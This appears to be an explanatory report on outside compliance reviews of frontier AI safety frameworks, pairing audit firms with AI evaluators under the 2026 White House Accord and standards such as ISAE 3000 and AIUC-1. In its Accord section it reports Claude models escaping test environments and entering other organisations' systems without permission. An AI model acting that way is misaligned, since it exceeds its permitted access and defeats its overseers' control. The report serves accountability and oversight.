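# Joint Reviews of AI Safety Commitments by General Audit Firms and AI Specialists

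## Safety commitments and outside assurance

A safety framework is a policy that states which dangerous capabilities an AI company tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies write these policies themselves, and most interested parties have no good way to check whether a company follows its own. In 2025, researchers proposed joint reviews by a general assurance firm and an AI specialist. A general assurance firm audits or attests in many industries and has experience checking whether organisations follow their own rules. An AI specialist mainly tests AI systems or audits how companies build and use them, and can find out what a model does. The proposal became more urgent in December 2026, when six large developers agreed with the White House to hire external auditors before the end of the month.

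### What a safety framework contains

METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and the first company published one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Nvidia, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

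Most of these policies are conditional promises. Nine of the twelve name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company took new precautions. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Some thresholds are fairly exact. Anthropic's policy at the time set one for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds instead, arguing that the science of measuring these risks was still young and needed flexibility.

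The companies tie their promises to the thresholds. Nine state when or how often they will run their tests, and seven promise to test for a model's full ability, since a weaker test could miss a threshold that the model has crossed. Eleven promise to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven also promise safeguards on how people can use the model. Eight give conditions for stopping a release, and seven for stopping development. All twelve provide for revising their policies, and some have since rewritten them, so a reviewer has to first establish which version applied on which date.

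In its framework, for example, Amazon promises that once evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". To know whether Amazon has kept that promise, a reader would need to know which evaluations the team ran, what the results were, who decided whether the model had crossed the threshold, which safeguards the team applied and whether they worked. A published policy cannot include this information, because the events happen later and inside the company.

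### Who cannot see whether a company keeps its word

The obvious outsiders are customers, governments and the public. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds senior managers, directors and employees on other projects, who are easier to overlook. They may know little more than the public about what the testing team did last month, and directors do not learn whether anyone follows a framework just by approving it.

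Developers also cannot tell whether their rivals are taking the precautions they advertise, which gives them a reason to assume they are not and to relax their own. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. Credible evidence of compliance could reduce the pressure to relax precautions.

A company could have its own staff do the checking, which is cheaper and protects its secrets better, but outsiders have less reason to believe the result. Homewood and colleagues also expect an outside review to improve conduct directly. They cite research in which employees performed better when they anticipated an audit, and sometimes told a reviewer about problems they had kept from their managers. That research was done in other settings, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Homewood and colleagues also give reasons why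 staff might say less to a reviewer: fear of retaliation, pay that depends on a product's release, and worry that a written record of a known hazard will later help prove negligence.

Outside review also creates a security risk, because reviewers may see details of a company's defences, suppliers and unreleased products. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that originated with third parties. Banks and cloud providers face the same risk and still routinely undergo private security reviews, which suggests that companies can manage it, though smaller developers may struggle to afford this.

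### What makes a check an assurance engagement

In accounting, assurance is a conclusion that an independent party reaches by measuring something against stated criteria, and that other people can rely on. The work that produces this conclusion is called an assurance engagement, and it has seven parts.

A company might promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. In a review of that promise, the company is the party under review, and it usually pays for the work. The reviewer is a separate party with no stake in the result. The users of the report are the people who will act on it, such as directors, customers or a government department. The subject matter is what the company did about testing over a stated period, perhaps one year's releases. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging that conduct: whether a test took place, whether it came before the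 release date, and whether the official named in the policy approved the result. The evidence might include test logs, release records, interviews and a repeat of the test itself. The conclusion is the reviewer's written judgment on whether the conduct met the criteria.

If the company is the only user, the work is closer to consulting than to assurance. If nobody has fixed the criteria, readers get only an expert's opinion and cannot tell what would have counted as failure. A model evaluation, in which a specialist measures what a system can do, may show that a model gives novices dangerous help with a pathogen. That is worth knowing, but it does not by itself show whether the company kept a promise. The finding becomes evidence in an assurance engagement only when someone connects it to a criterion.

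Assurance reports also come in two standard levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the reviewer collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states positively that, in the reviewer's opinion, the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less, often relying mainly on enquiries and on analysis of the company's own figures or documents. The reviewer then states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply. In the biological-weapons example, a reviewer giving limited assurance might question the testing team and read its summary documents. A reviewer giving reasonable assurance would probably also trace releases back to the underlying logs and check that the logs were genuine. Neither level is a guarantee. A hurried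 reader can easily mistake the negative wording for the positive, and a press release can make that mistake more likely.

In financial reporting, a review of a company's accounts gives limited assurance and an audit gives reasonable assurance. Homewood and colleagues instead distinguish reviews from audits mainly by the source of the obligation. In their terms, a compliance review checks a company against a standard it has imposed on itself, while a compliance audit is required by law, as under the European Union's Digital Services Act for certain large online platforms. They add that audits tend to be more formal and to give more confidence. A compliance review of a safety framework is therefore an outside check of whether a company does what its framework promises. The term does not specify a level of assurance, so the reviewer and the company have to choose one and state it.

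A compliance review also does not assess whether the company's promises are good enough. An adequacy review does this by judging whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it to the letter. A company may comply perfectly with a weak framework, or breach a demanding one in a detail that makes little difference to safety. Compliance is easier to review because the company's own text provides at least a starting point for the criteria, whereas adequacy reviewers have no such text. METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Without one, two competent and honest reviewers could examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions.

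Compliance reviews check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. This is arguably less important than whether the commitments are adequate, and these reviews may even reward a company for promising little. But establishing compliance is a necessary step towards judging safety, because an adequacy review depends on facts about what the company actually does. A framework that looks sound on paper protects nobody if the testing team ignores it. A compliance report is misleading if it lets readers think the reviewer has also taken the remaining steps, such as judging whether the commitments are adequate.

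### Two kinds of firm

General assurance firms already do this sort of work for other clients. The best known are the Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which in 2017 audited every company in the S&P 500 index of large American corporations. Besides financial accounts, they examine compliance with laws such as the Digital Services Act and with companies' internal environmental and social policies. They have methods for sampling records and handling confidential material, and reputations that investors and ministers will recognise. They are weaker on AI itself. Each of the Big Four has set up a team for responsible AI, but Homewood and colleagues found that these teams do not usually work on the most advanced models. Homewood and colleagues also doubted whether the firms would want the business, which is small compared with their existing work and could damage their reputations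 if a review went wrong.

AI specialists have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. METR and Apollo Research test advanced models for dangerous abilities, examine the safeguards around them, and have working relationships with the developers. Other specialists, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, audit organisations against AI standards and laws, usually for companies that use AI systems rather than those that build the largest ones. The testing organisations are small and, according to Homewood and colleagues, had never carried out a compliance review as of 2025. A firm expert in measuring models may have little practice in checking whether a committee actually met or someone only wrote minutes for it afterwards.

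Homewood and colleagues rated six types of reviewer and then considered combinations. Their three model approaches all include a Big Four firm. It works alone in the "minimalist" version, with an evaluation firm such as METR in the "more ambitious" version, and with a wider set of domain experts in the "comprehensive" version. The argument for pairing an audit firm with an evaluation firm is that each provides what the other lacks. Homewood and colleagues also mention drawbacks: pairing requires extra contracts, employees may not know which reviewer is responsible for what, and accountability could be less clear when two organisations share a result.

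Homewood and colleagues based this proposal on the record of audits in other industries and did not test a joint review. At least one author is affiliated with METR, a candidate for the work. The argument also assumes a skills gap that may not last, since an accounting firm could hire people who know how to test models, and a specialist with enough money could learn to run compliance reviews. Still, demand for outside reviews already existed when the paper came out, because Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning them to check compliance with their frameworks.

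### The White House Accord

The question became pressing in 2026, after Anthropic reported four accidents in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies nonetheless have safety frameworks.

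The Accord asks for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, and the text does not define "auditor" or "evaluator".

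On a plain reading, the "or" lets a company satisfy the third layer with an accounting firm that has never tested a model, or with a testing organisation that has never examined a company's controls. The Accord permits a joint review by both but does not call for one. The National Law Review notes that it also sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and no duty to report in a particular form or to publish the result. The National Law Review finds these omissions understandable in a brief voluntary document, and argues that a general requirement of effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) is more critical, writing that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. She thinks the work needs both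 technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background alone qualifies a person to judge every part of an AI system. Her company sells AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules, but the Accord's text does leave the gap she describes.

The third layer also sets a modest benchmark. The outsider is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" by the company. This is closer to reviewing compliance than to reviewing whether the measures are adequate. A strict auditor might go further by citing the first layer, which calls for "robust" controls, but the Accord includes no measure of robustness.

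The signatories agreed to deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force. SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. According to CNA's report of the White House statement, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", and to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance with the Accord. The Accord remains nonbinding, as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes,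 quoting the news site Semafor.

The wording changed between September and December. "Monitor model safety" is broader and vaguer than assessing whether controls work. The board committee is to measure its company against the Accord, which is a different benchmark from the company's safety framework. The December deadline applies to hiring an auditor, and the milestones CNA lists don't include a date for the auditor's first report.

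The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls awkwardly, a month before a company must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will examine. Until then, the criteria have to come from somewhere else. The safety frameworks are the natural source, since all six signatories had published one by March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft.

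## Choosing the firms and the contract that joins them

The Accord lets each company choose its own outside auditor. A company that wants both an audit firm and an AI specialist also has to decide how to contract with them. That decision largely determines who plans the review, who signs the conclusion and who is responsible for it.

### Six kinds of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues graded six kinds of firm as high, medium or low on five criteria: knowledge of AI, experience managing risk, experience with compliance reviews, public reputation, and ability to handle sensitive information. The two kinds of AI specialist among them are evaluation firms, such as METR, and AI audit firms, such as BABL AI. This table shows their grades and adds numbers that are not theirs, counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1.

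| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Reputation | Sensitive information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low (1) | High (3) | High (3) | High (3) | High (3) | 13 |
| Evaluation firms | High (3) | Medium (2) | Low (1) | High (3) | Medium (2) | 11 |
| Security audit firms | Low (1) | High (3) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | High (3) | 11 |
| Consulting firms | Low (1) | High (3) | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) | 10 |
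| AI audit firms | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Low (1) | 9 |
| Law firms | Low (1) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | 9 |

Homewood and colleagues based the grades on judgement, giving a short reason for each one, and did not measure any firm's knowledge or discretion. They cite research in favour of the Big Four, including one study suggesting that Big Four audits reduce corporate risk more than other firms' audits do, and another that found collusion and fraud less likely. Those findings come from the firms' established business and may not carry over to AI. A single grade for a whole category also hides differences within it. Homewood and colleagues note that the quality of a Big Four audit may depend on the partner in charge, and that partners with experience of AI governance may not be available yet.

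Security audit firms, such as NCC Group and Mandiant, look for weaknesses in a client's computer systems and are used to handling secrets, but they know little about advanced models. Consulting firms such as McKinsey match the Big Four on risk management and confidentiality, but most do not offer structured compliance reviews. Law firms are good at investigations and interviews, and in many countries legal privilege can protect what they find from disclosure. A company may welcome that protection, but it does little for a review meant to inform outsiders. AI audit firms' only low grade is for handling sensitive information, because their usual clients use AI systems rather than build them and have needed less security than a bank or a defence contractor.

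The five criteria also leave out independence, price and the number of staff a firm can spare, all of which a buyer would want to know. They give no credit for skill in testing computer security, yet a security audit firm may be the best judge of a promise to protect model weights, even if its total score is low.

### How the market has moved

The grades date from May 2025. In June, *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), a trade-press article relaying a Financial Times report, described all four firms as rushing to develop services that would tell clients which AI products to trust. PwC's British arm was about to launch one. Its chief technology officer for audit said the firm already did some checks on clients' AI tools, such as measuring a chatbot's accuracy and looking for bias. In July, a press release for CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust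 in AI* (2025) quoted a researcher at the organisation as saying that many accounting firms were "still exploring" AI assurance.

Checking a chatbot for accuracy is very different from testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. On this evidence, the Big Four's low grade for AI knowledge still looked fair in mid-2025. Accenture and Schellman, which are general firms outside the Big Four, have since moved closer to technical testing through deals with AI specialists. Accenture's is with the AI company Faculty, and Schellman's is with AIUC, the company behind a certification standard for AI agents.

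The supply of specialists is harder to judge. According to the same trade-press article, hundreds of British firms offer some form of AI assurance, but government research found that the providers are often AI developers themselves. For the most advanced models the pool is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that there are no technical standards for measuring dangerous capabilities. Assessors therefore design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Developers have an interest in describing qualified assessors as scarce, since a shortage gives them a reason to commission fewer assessments. But the low number of organisations is consistent with what Homewood and colleagues found.

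Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes three jobs that developers give to outside assessors. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, examining whether they measure what they should, or reviewing the argument from results to a safety claim. In robustness work, the assessor tests the model with its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor provides the developer with expertise or extra staff. Confirmation and robustness work can both produce evidence for a compliance review. Supplementation is closer to doing the developer's own work, so a developer choosing a specialist needs to consider what that specialist has already done for it. The developer also needs to match the specialist to the promise under review. Frontier Model Forum recommends a cybersecurity specialist for replicating tests of cyber risk and a biologist for tests of biological risk,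 and few small organisations will have both.

METR, the specialist that people mention most often for this work, explicitly denied being an auditor in a statement from the period of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release. METR's top priority was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to write test protocols that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. The statement is old, and METR was already open to formal third-party work at the time. But a lead reviewer signs the conclusion and takes responsibility for work done by others, and an organisation with METR's priorities might reasonably prefer to supply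 tests to that firm rather than take on the role itself.

### Scoring a pair

Each of the six kinds of firm has at least one low grade, which is the basic argument for combining two of them. The simplest way to score a pair is to take the better grade on each criterion, assuming that either firm can supply what the other lacks. A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm then score 15, the maximum. The evaluation firm contributes knowledge of AI, the Big Four firm contributes risk management, compliance reviews and confidentiality, and both have high grades for reputation. A security audit firm and an evaluation firm score 14, because neither has more than a medium grade for compliance reviews.

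This method gives the wrong answer on confidentiality. Homewood and colleagues expect a Big Four firm paired with an evaluation firm to remain highly able to handle sensitive information. But if both firms hold a company's secrets, a thief can target whichever protects them less well. The lower grade should therefore count for this criterion, which reduces the totals to 14 for the Big Four pair and 13 for the security pair. A company could recover some of the lost point by keeping its most sensitive documents from the evaluation firm. It could not withhold all of them, because an evaluator needs evaluation results and reviewers' own tests, which Homewood and colleagues class among the most confidential sources.

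After this correction, adding an evaluation firm to a Big Four firm raises the total only from 13 to 14. The pair gains two points for knowledge of AI and loses one for confidentiality. On these numbers, a company that gave confidentiality more than twice the weight of AI knowledge would do better to hire the Big Four firm alone. A Big Four firm paired with an AI audit firm scores 12, one point less than the Big Four firm alone.

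Adding up grades is crude in any case, because the steps from low to medium and from medium to high may not be equal. If medium counts as 2.5 instead of 2, law firms overtake consulting firms, by 11 to 10.5. Comparing the grades on each criterion is safer. If a pair's confidentiality grade is the lower of its two firms' grades, the Big Four pair equals the security pair on four criteria and beats it on compliance reviews, so it comes out ahead whatever numbers or weights one chooses. This method can't settle whether the Big Four pair is better than a Big Four firm alone, because that depends on how much a company values knowledge of AI against the risk of a leak.

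The scores also rest on the assumption that expertise passes from one firm to the other, which may not happen. METR's account of the GPT-4 pilot shows how this could matter. The evaluators tested early versions of the model, could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which had improved in ways relevant to the risk in question. An accountant checking a promise to test before release might find a report dated before the launch and record a pass. An evaluator would know that the result might not hold for the released model, but might not know that someone else was about to rely on it as proof of compliance. Together, the two firms would know enough to spot the problem, but they would still miss it unless they talked.

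### Four ways to join two firms

Homewood and colleagues describe three contract structures: the AI company can hire each firm separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts part of the work to another. A general firm can also buy a specialist firm and do the whole review itself. Homewood and colleagues give no prices, but the four arrangements distribute the costs differently.

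With separate contracts, the AI company divides the work between the two firms. Each firm plans its own part, signs its own report and is responsible for its contents. Neither can tone down the other's findings. The company has to negotiate two sets of terms and two confidentiality agreements, and its staff may have to explain the same process twice. Employees may not know which firm is entitled to ask for what. More seriously, a commitment can go unchecked because neither report covers it. The audit firm might confirm that the company ran a test, and the specialist might confirm that the model is dangerous, while nobody checks whether the company acted on the result as its framework requires. Unless one firm agrees to combine the findings, no one signs a conclusion on overall compliance.

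A consortium gives the company one contract and one plan, which the member firms draw up together. The firms also have to agree on fees, who signs the report, and what happens if they disagree. Those negotiations take time, which the company will probably pay for. If both firms sign, readers may not know which firm made which judgment, and each firm may have relied on the other to catch mistakes. If only one signs, the consortium is hard to distinguish from a subcontract. The closest evidence on shared signatures comes from research on joint audits of company accounts.

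When a lead reviewer hires the specialist as a subcontractor, the lead plans the engagement, instructs the specialist and signs the report. The AI company deals with one firm and pays one bill, which includes the specialist's fee and probably a charge for managing the specialist. Homewood and colleagues suggest that choosing a Big Four firm with existing subcontractors could limit the cost of setting up the review. They associate confusion about roles mainly with separate contracts and consortia, whereas a subcontract puts one firm in charge. The disadvantage is that the specialist can communicate with the public only through the lead. If the specialist reports that a safeguard worked in nine tests but that it had no time for a tenth, the lead decides whether to tell readers that the tenth test was not done.

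The Big Four routinely hire experts in this way. They also occasionally work as subcontractors, for example by lending staff to a client's internal audit team. So an AI specialist could in principle lead a review and bring in accountants, but it would have to meet the conditions that assurance standards set for whoever signs the report.

When a general firm buys a specialist, the technical staff become colleagues of the auditors. One firm plans and signs the review, so there is little confusion about who is responsible, and the AI company has no second contract to negotiate. The buyer pays heavily at the start but can spread the cost over many clients. Daily contact may also be the best way to get accountants and evaluators to understand each other. But disagreements between the evaluators and the partner in charge become an internal matter, and outsiders can no longer rely on the reputation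 of a second organisation, which was part of the reason for a joint review. The buyer also takes on any business relationships the specialist has with AI companies, and evaluators who dislike the new owner can leave.

### Which standards apply

Accountants have long relied on other experts, from property valuers to actuaries, and the profession's standards set out what the signing firm must do. The closest fit for a compliance review is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information. In the United States, the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) serve the same purpose. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, has two further relevant standards. *AS 1210* deals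 with specialists whom an auditor hires, and *AS 1206* with dividing responsibility between two accounting firms. Both apply to audits of financial accounts, so they would not govern a review of a safety framework, but they are more detailed than ISAE 3000 and show how a regulator has answered the same questions. The PCAOB's broader *AT Section 101* covers reports by certified public accountants on other subjects that are someone else's responsibility.

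The contract determines which rules apply to the specialist. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) distinguishes specialists who work for the company under audit, those the audit firm employs, and those it engages from outside, and each group has its own standard. ISAE 3000 makes similar distinctions. If METR tests a model under a separate contract with the developer and the audit firm later uses the result, METR will probably count as the developer's expert. If the audit firm hired METR as a subcontractor, METR would be the auditor's external expert. If the firm bought METR, METR's staff would become internal experts. The audit firm's duties towards the evaluators' work would differ in each case, even if the same people ran the same test.

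Any competent practitioner, accountant or not, may sign a report under ISAE 3000, provided that the practitioner's firm has quality controls, and its people follow ethical rules, at least as demanding as the accounting profession's own. The engagement partner, who is the individual in charge, needs skill in assurance gained "through extensive training and practical application" and must also know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. An experienced audit partner who knows nothing about AI would therefore not qualify to lead a review of a safety framework, and neither would an excellent evaluator who had never run an assurance engagement. Whichever firm supplies the partner, it cannot rely on the other for all the expertise it lacks, because the partner needs some of both kinds.

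### How the signing firm judges the specialist

Under ISAE 3000, a firm that wants to use an expert's work must evaluate whether the expert has the competence, capabilities and objectivity for the task. For an outside expert, this includes asking about interests and relationships that could threaten objectivity. The firm must also understand the expert's field well enough, agree with the expert on the nature, scope and objectives of the work, and evaluate whether the finished work is adequate for the firm's purposes.

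A new paragraph in ISAE 3000, 52A, explicitly bars a firm from using an expert's work if the firm decides that the expert lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that this ban was already implicit in the corresponding standard for financial audits, but several of those the board consulted wanted it in writing, so the board added it to both standards. The change applies to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so it would cover a review under ISAE 3000 that began in the last two weeks before the deadline for hiring an auditor. Some of those consulted worried about places where experts are scarce, and asked the board to confirm that safeguards can deal with threats to an expert's objectivity. The IAASB decided that its standards already allow this, and the ethics rules for accountants add their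 own conditions.

The PCAOB is more specific about competence. It has the auditor consider the specialist's professional certification, licence or accreditation, experience in the type of work in question, and reputation and standing in the field. An actuary or an engineer can usually offer all three. A licence for evaluators of advanced AI would be of little use even if it existed, because there are no agreed technical standards to certify anyone against, so the auditor has to rely on experience and reputation. The experience also has to be in the relevant type of testing. An organisation may have tested many models for skill at hacking but none for help with pathogens, and a strong reputation would not make up for that.

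The audit firm hires a specialist because it lacks the specialist's knowledge, but it then has to judge whether the specialist did the work well. ISAE 3000 requires only a sufficient understanding of the field, which is less than the ability to do the work. If the specialist tests whether a model helps novices with a virus, the audit partner should be able to ask whether the testers used the released model, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and what result would have changed their minds. The partner does not need to be able to design the test. If the partner cannot follow the answers, hiring a better-known specialist will not help. A second specialist could check the first one's work, but this would cost more, and the field has few available specialists, many of whom know each other.

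Under AS 1210, the auditor and the specialist document their agreement on what the specialist is responsible for, who will test the company's data, who will evaluate the important assumptions and methods, and what the specialist will report. The auditor also has to tell the specialist about matters that could affect the work, and to coordinate the specialist's work with that of the rest of the team. If a developer has promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, the agreement might provide that the specialist will rerun some of the developer's tests on the released version and judge whether the original testers drew out the model's full capabilities, while the audit firm establishes when the tests took place and who approved the results. Someone also has to confirm that the model the specialist tested is the one named in the release records, because the specialist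 and the audit firm could otherwise be reviewing different models.

Once the specialist reports, the auditor compares the findings with the agreed task and the other evidence. AS 1210 calls for a closer review when the specialist's work matters more to the conclusion, when the risk of a false statement by the company is higher, or when the specialist is less skilled. The auditor ordinarily has to do further work if the report contains limitations that affect how the auditor can use it, if important assumptions lack a reasonable basis, or if the methods were unsuitable. Under such a rule, the GPT-4 pilot could not have supported a conclusion about the released model without more testing, as OpenAI acknowledged in its published report on the model. Such caveats are common in AI evaluation and are part of honest reporting, but a lead reviewer has to act on each one that affects the conclusion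 and should allow time and money for this in the contract.

Model evaluators could be classed either as IT staff or as specialists from another field. AS 1210 does not apply to people with specialised skill in information technology, because the PCAOB regards that as a branch of auditing. They come under the standard for supervising the audit team. An auditor would therefore have to supervise evaluators classed as IT staff, but would assess the skill of those classed as specialists and then evaluate their work. Treating evaluators as specialists seems better for tests of biological risk, which require knowledge that no audit firm would claim to have. Someone who checks whether access logs are genuine seems much more like an ordinary IT auditor.

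### When responsibility can be divided

A lead reviewer that uses an expert is still responsible for the conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, the engagement partner must be able to take part in the expert's work enough to accept that responsibility. The same applies if the lead uses the assurance work of another practitioner outside its team. The report may mention an expert, but it must not imply that the expert's involvement reduces the signing firm's responsibility. Even a true sentence such as "METR evaluated the safeguards, and we relied on its findings" might break this rule if readers took it to mean that the audit firm had no view of its own on the safeguards.

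Sole responsibility gives the lead a reason to choose its specialist carefully and read the results closely. It may also make the lead cautious about hiring a specialist at all, because it would be responsible for work it can only partly check. An audit firm in that position might leave the technical promises out of the review, or propose limited assurance when the client wanted reasonable assurance.

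American rules for financial audits let firms divide responsibility, within narrow limits. AS 1206 covers the case where one firm audits most of a group of companies and another audits a subsidiary. The lead auditor must obtain written confirmation that the other firm is independent and licensed. The other firm must have audited the subsidiary and issued its own report under PCAOB standards, and it must be registered with the PCAOB if it played a substantial role. In its report, the lead auditor names the other firm and discloses how much of the accounts that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets or revenue. In the PCAOB's model wording, the lead auditor states that it did not audit the subsidiary and that its opinion on that part rests solely on the other firm's report.

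If the lead has doubts about the other firm's qualifications or work, it cannot divide responsibility. It must audit the subsidiary itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign. Dividing responsibility is unusual even in financial audits; the PCAOB described such cases as infrequent when it adopted the standard, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB OKs Changes in the Oversight of Audits Involving Outside Auditors*. The wider reform was meant to increase the lead auditor's involvement in other auditors' work, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024). The reform applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024.

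A joint review of a safety framework could not use this route as it stands, because METR is not an accounting firm and could not issue an audit report under PCAOB standards. Even if regulators opened the rule to specialists, the requirement to disclose the size of each firm's share would remain an obstacle. A subsidiary's share of a group's revenue can be measured, but nobody can state what percentage of a safety framework consists of testing for biological weapons. Counting promises would not help, because one promise about weapons may matter more than a dozen about record-keeping. A divided report would have to list the commitments each firm examined and explain how much the overall conclusion depended on each.

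The AICPA's standards also separate specialists from other practitioners. AT-C 205 governs examinations in which a company first makes an assertion, for instance that it followed its safety framework during 2026, and an accountant then examines it. These examinations give reasonable assurance (Tysiac, Journal of Accountancy, 2020). O'Reilly's practitioner's guide, *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, covers the use of a specialist's work. Its companion, *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*, places the use of another practitioner's work under the rules common to all attestation engagements. An American lead reviewer would therefore have to decide early on whether its partner is a specialist or another practitioner. An organisation that tests models would most likely be a specialist, and a second accounting firm would be another practitioner.

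In May 2026 the Journal of Accountancy described proposed revisions to the AICPA's rules that would add requirements on using the work of a specialist hired by the company's management. For examinations under AT-C 205, the revisions would also add requirements on using information that another person has already reported on. Both situations would arise if an AI company hired an evaluation firm under a separate contract and then gave the results to its auditor.

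## How the arrangements of 2026 divide the work

Accounting firms and AI specialists already work together in one part of the market, certifying AI agents. The largest developers have made different arrangements, mostly with specialists alone. The arrangements differ in who sets the criteria, who tests the system, who examines documents and controls, who issues the result, and how often.

### Certifying AI agents

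AIUC-1 divides the work between the two kinds of firm most clearly. It is a certification standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as handling a complaint and issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the standard in 2025 and sets its criteria. It developed them with outside bodies, including a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. The criteria cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

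AIUC also tests the agent. It tries to make the agent misbehave in thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), an accounting firm that concentrates on IT compliance. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, says that the accounting firm conducting the audit reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC issues the certificate once the tests and the review are complete.

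Suppose a company claims that its customer-service agent never reveals one customer's records to another. AIUC can send the agent hundreds of messages designed to extract someone else's records and count how often it reveals them. That result applies only to the version AIUC tested. The auditor can check the code and configuration to confirm that customers are using the same version with the same safeguard switched on, and check the logs to confirm that nobody temporarily switched it off. Comparing the versions would catch the kind of mismatch that arose in METR's GPT-4 pilot.

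Under AIUC-1, the specialist issues the result and the accounting firm supplies evidence for it, the reverse of the usual subcontract. AIUC also decides which accounting firms may take part. It gave Sensiba provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then observed the firm's audit of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, before granting full accreditation. The same organisation publishes the standard, runs the tests, approves the auditors, issues the certificate and offers insurance for AI agents. The accounting firm's review is the main check on the process from outside AIUC, so it is important that the firm can report findings that AIUC would not welcome.

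AIUC tests certified agents every quarter. According to Sensiba, it also updates the AIUC-1 standard every quarter, so two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different criteria. Schellman and Sensiba do not say what share of agents fail or how often the auditor repeats its own review. Both firms sell these audits, and their announcements are better evidence of how AIUC-1 divides the work than of how well it catches problems.

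In August 2026 KPMG became the first Big Four firm with an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers aIQ Capture, a platform it built. KPMG put the platform through more than 900 technical tests for faults such as invented answers and weakness to prompt injection, an attack that uses planted instructions to take over an agent (KPMG, 2026). The firm took part as a customer, and the certificate does not make it an auditor under the standard.

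### The AICPA's offering with AIUC

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC partnered on a certification that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA also writes the criteria for SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its conclusion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. AIUC-1 therefore has the backing of the body whose members already issue SOC 2 reports.

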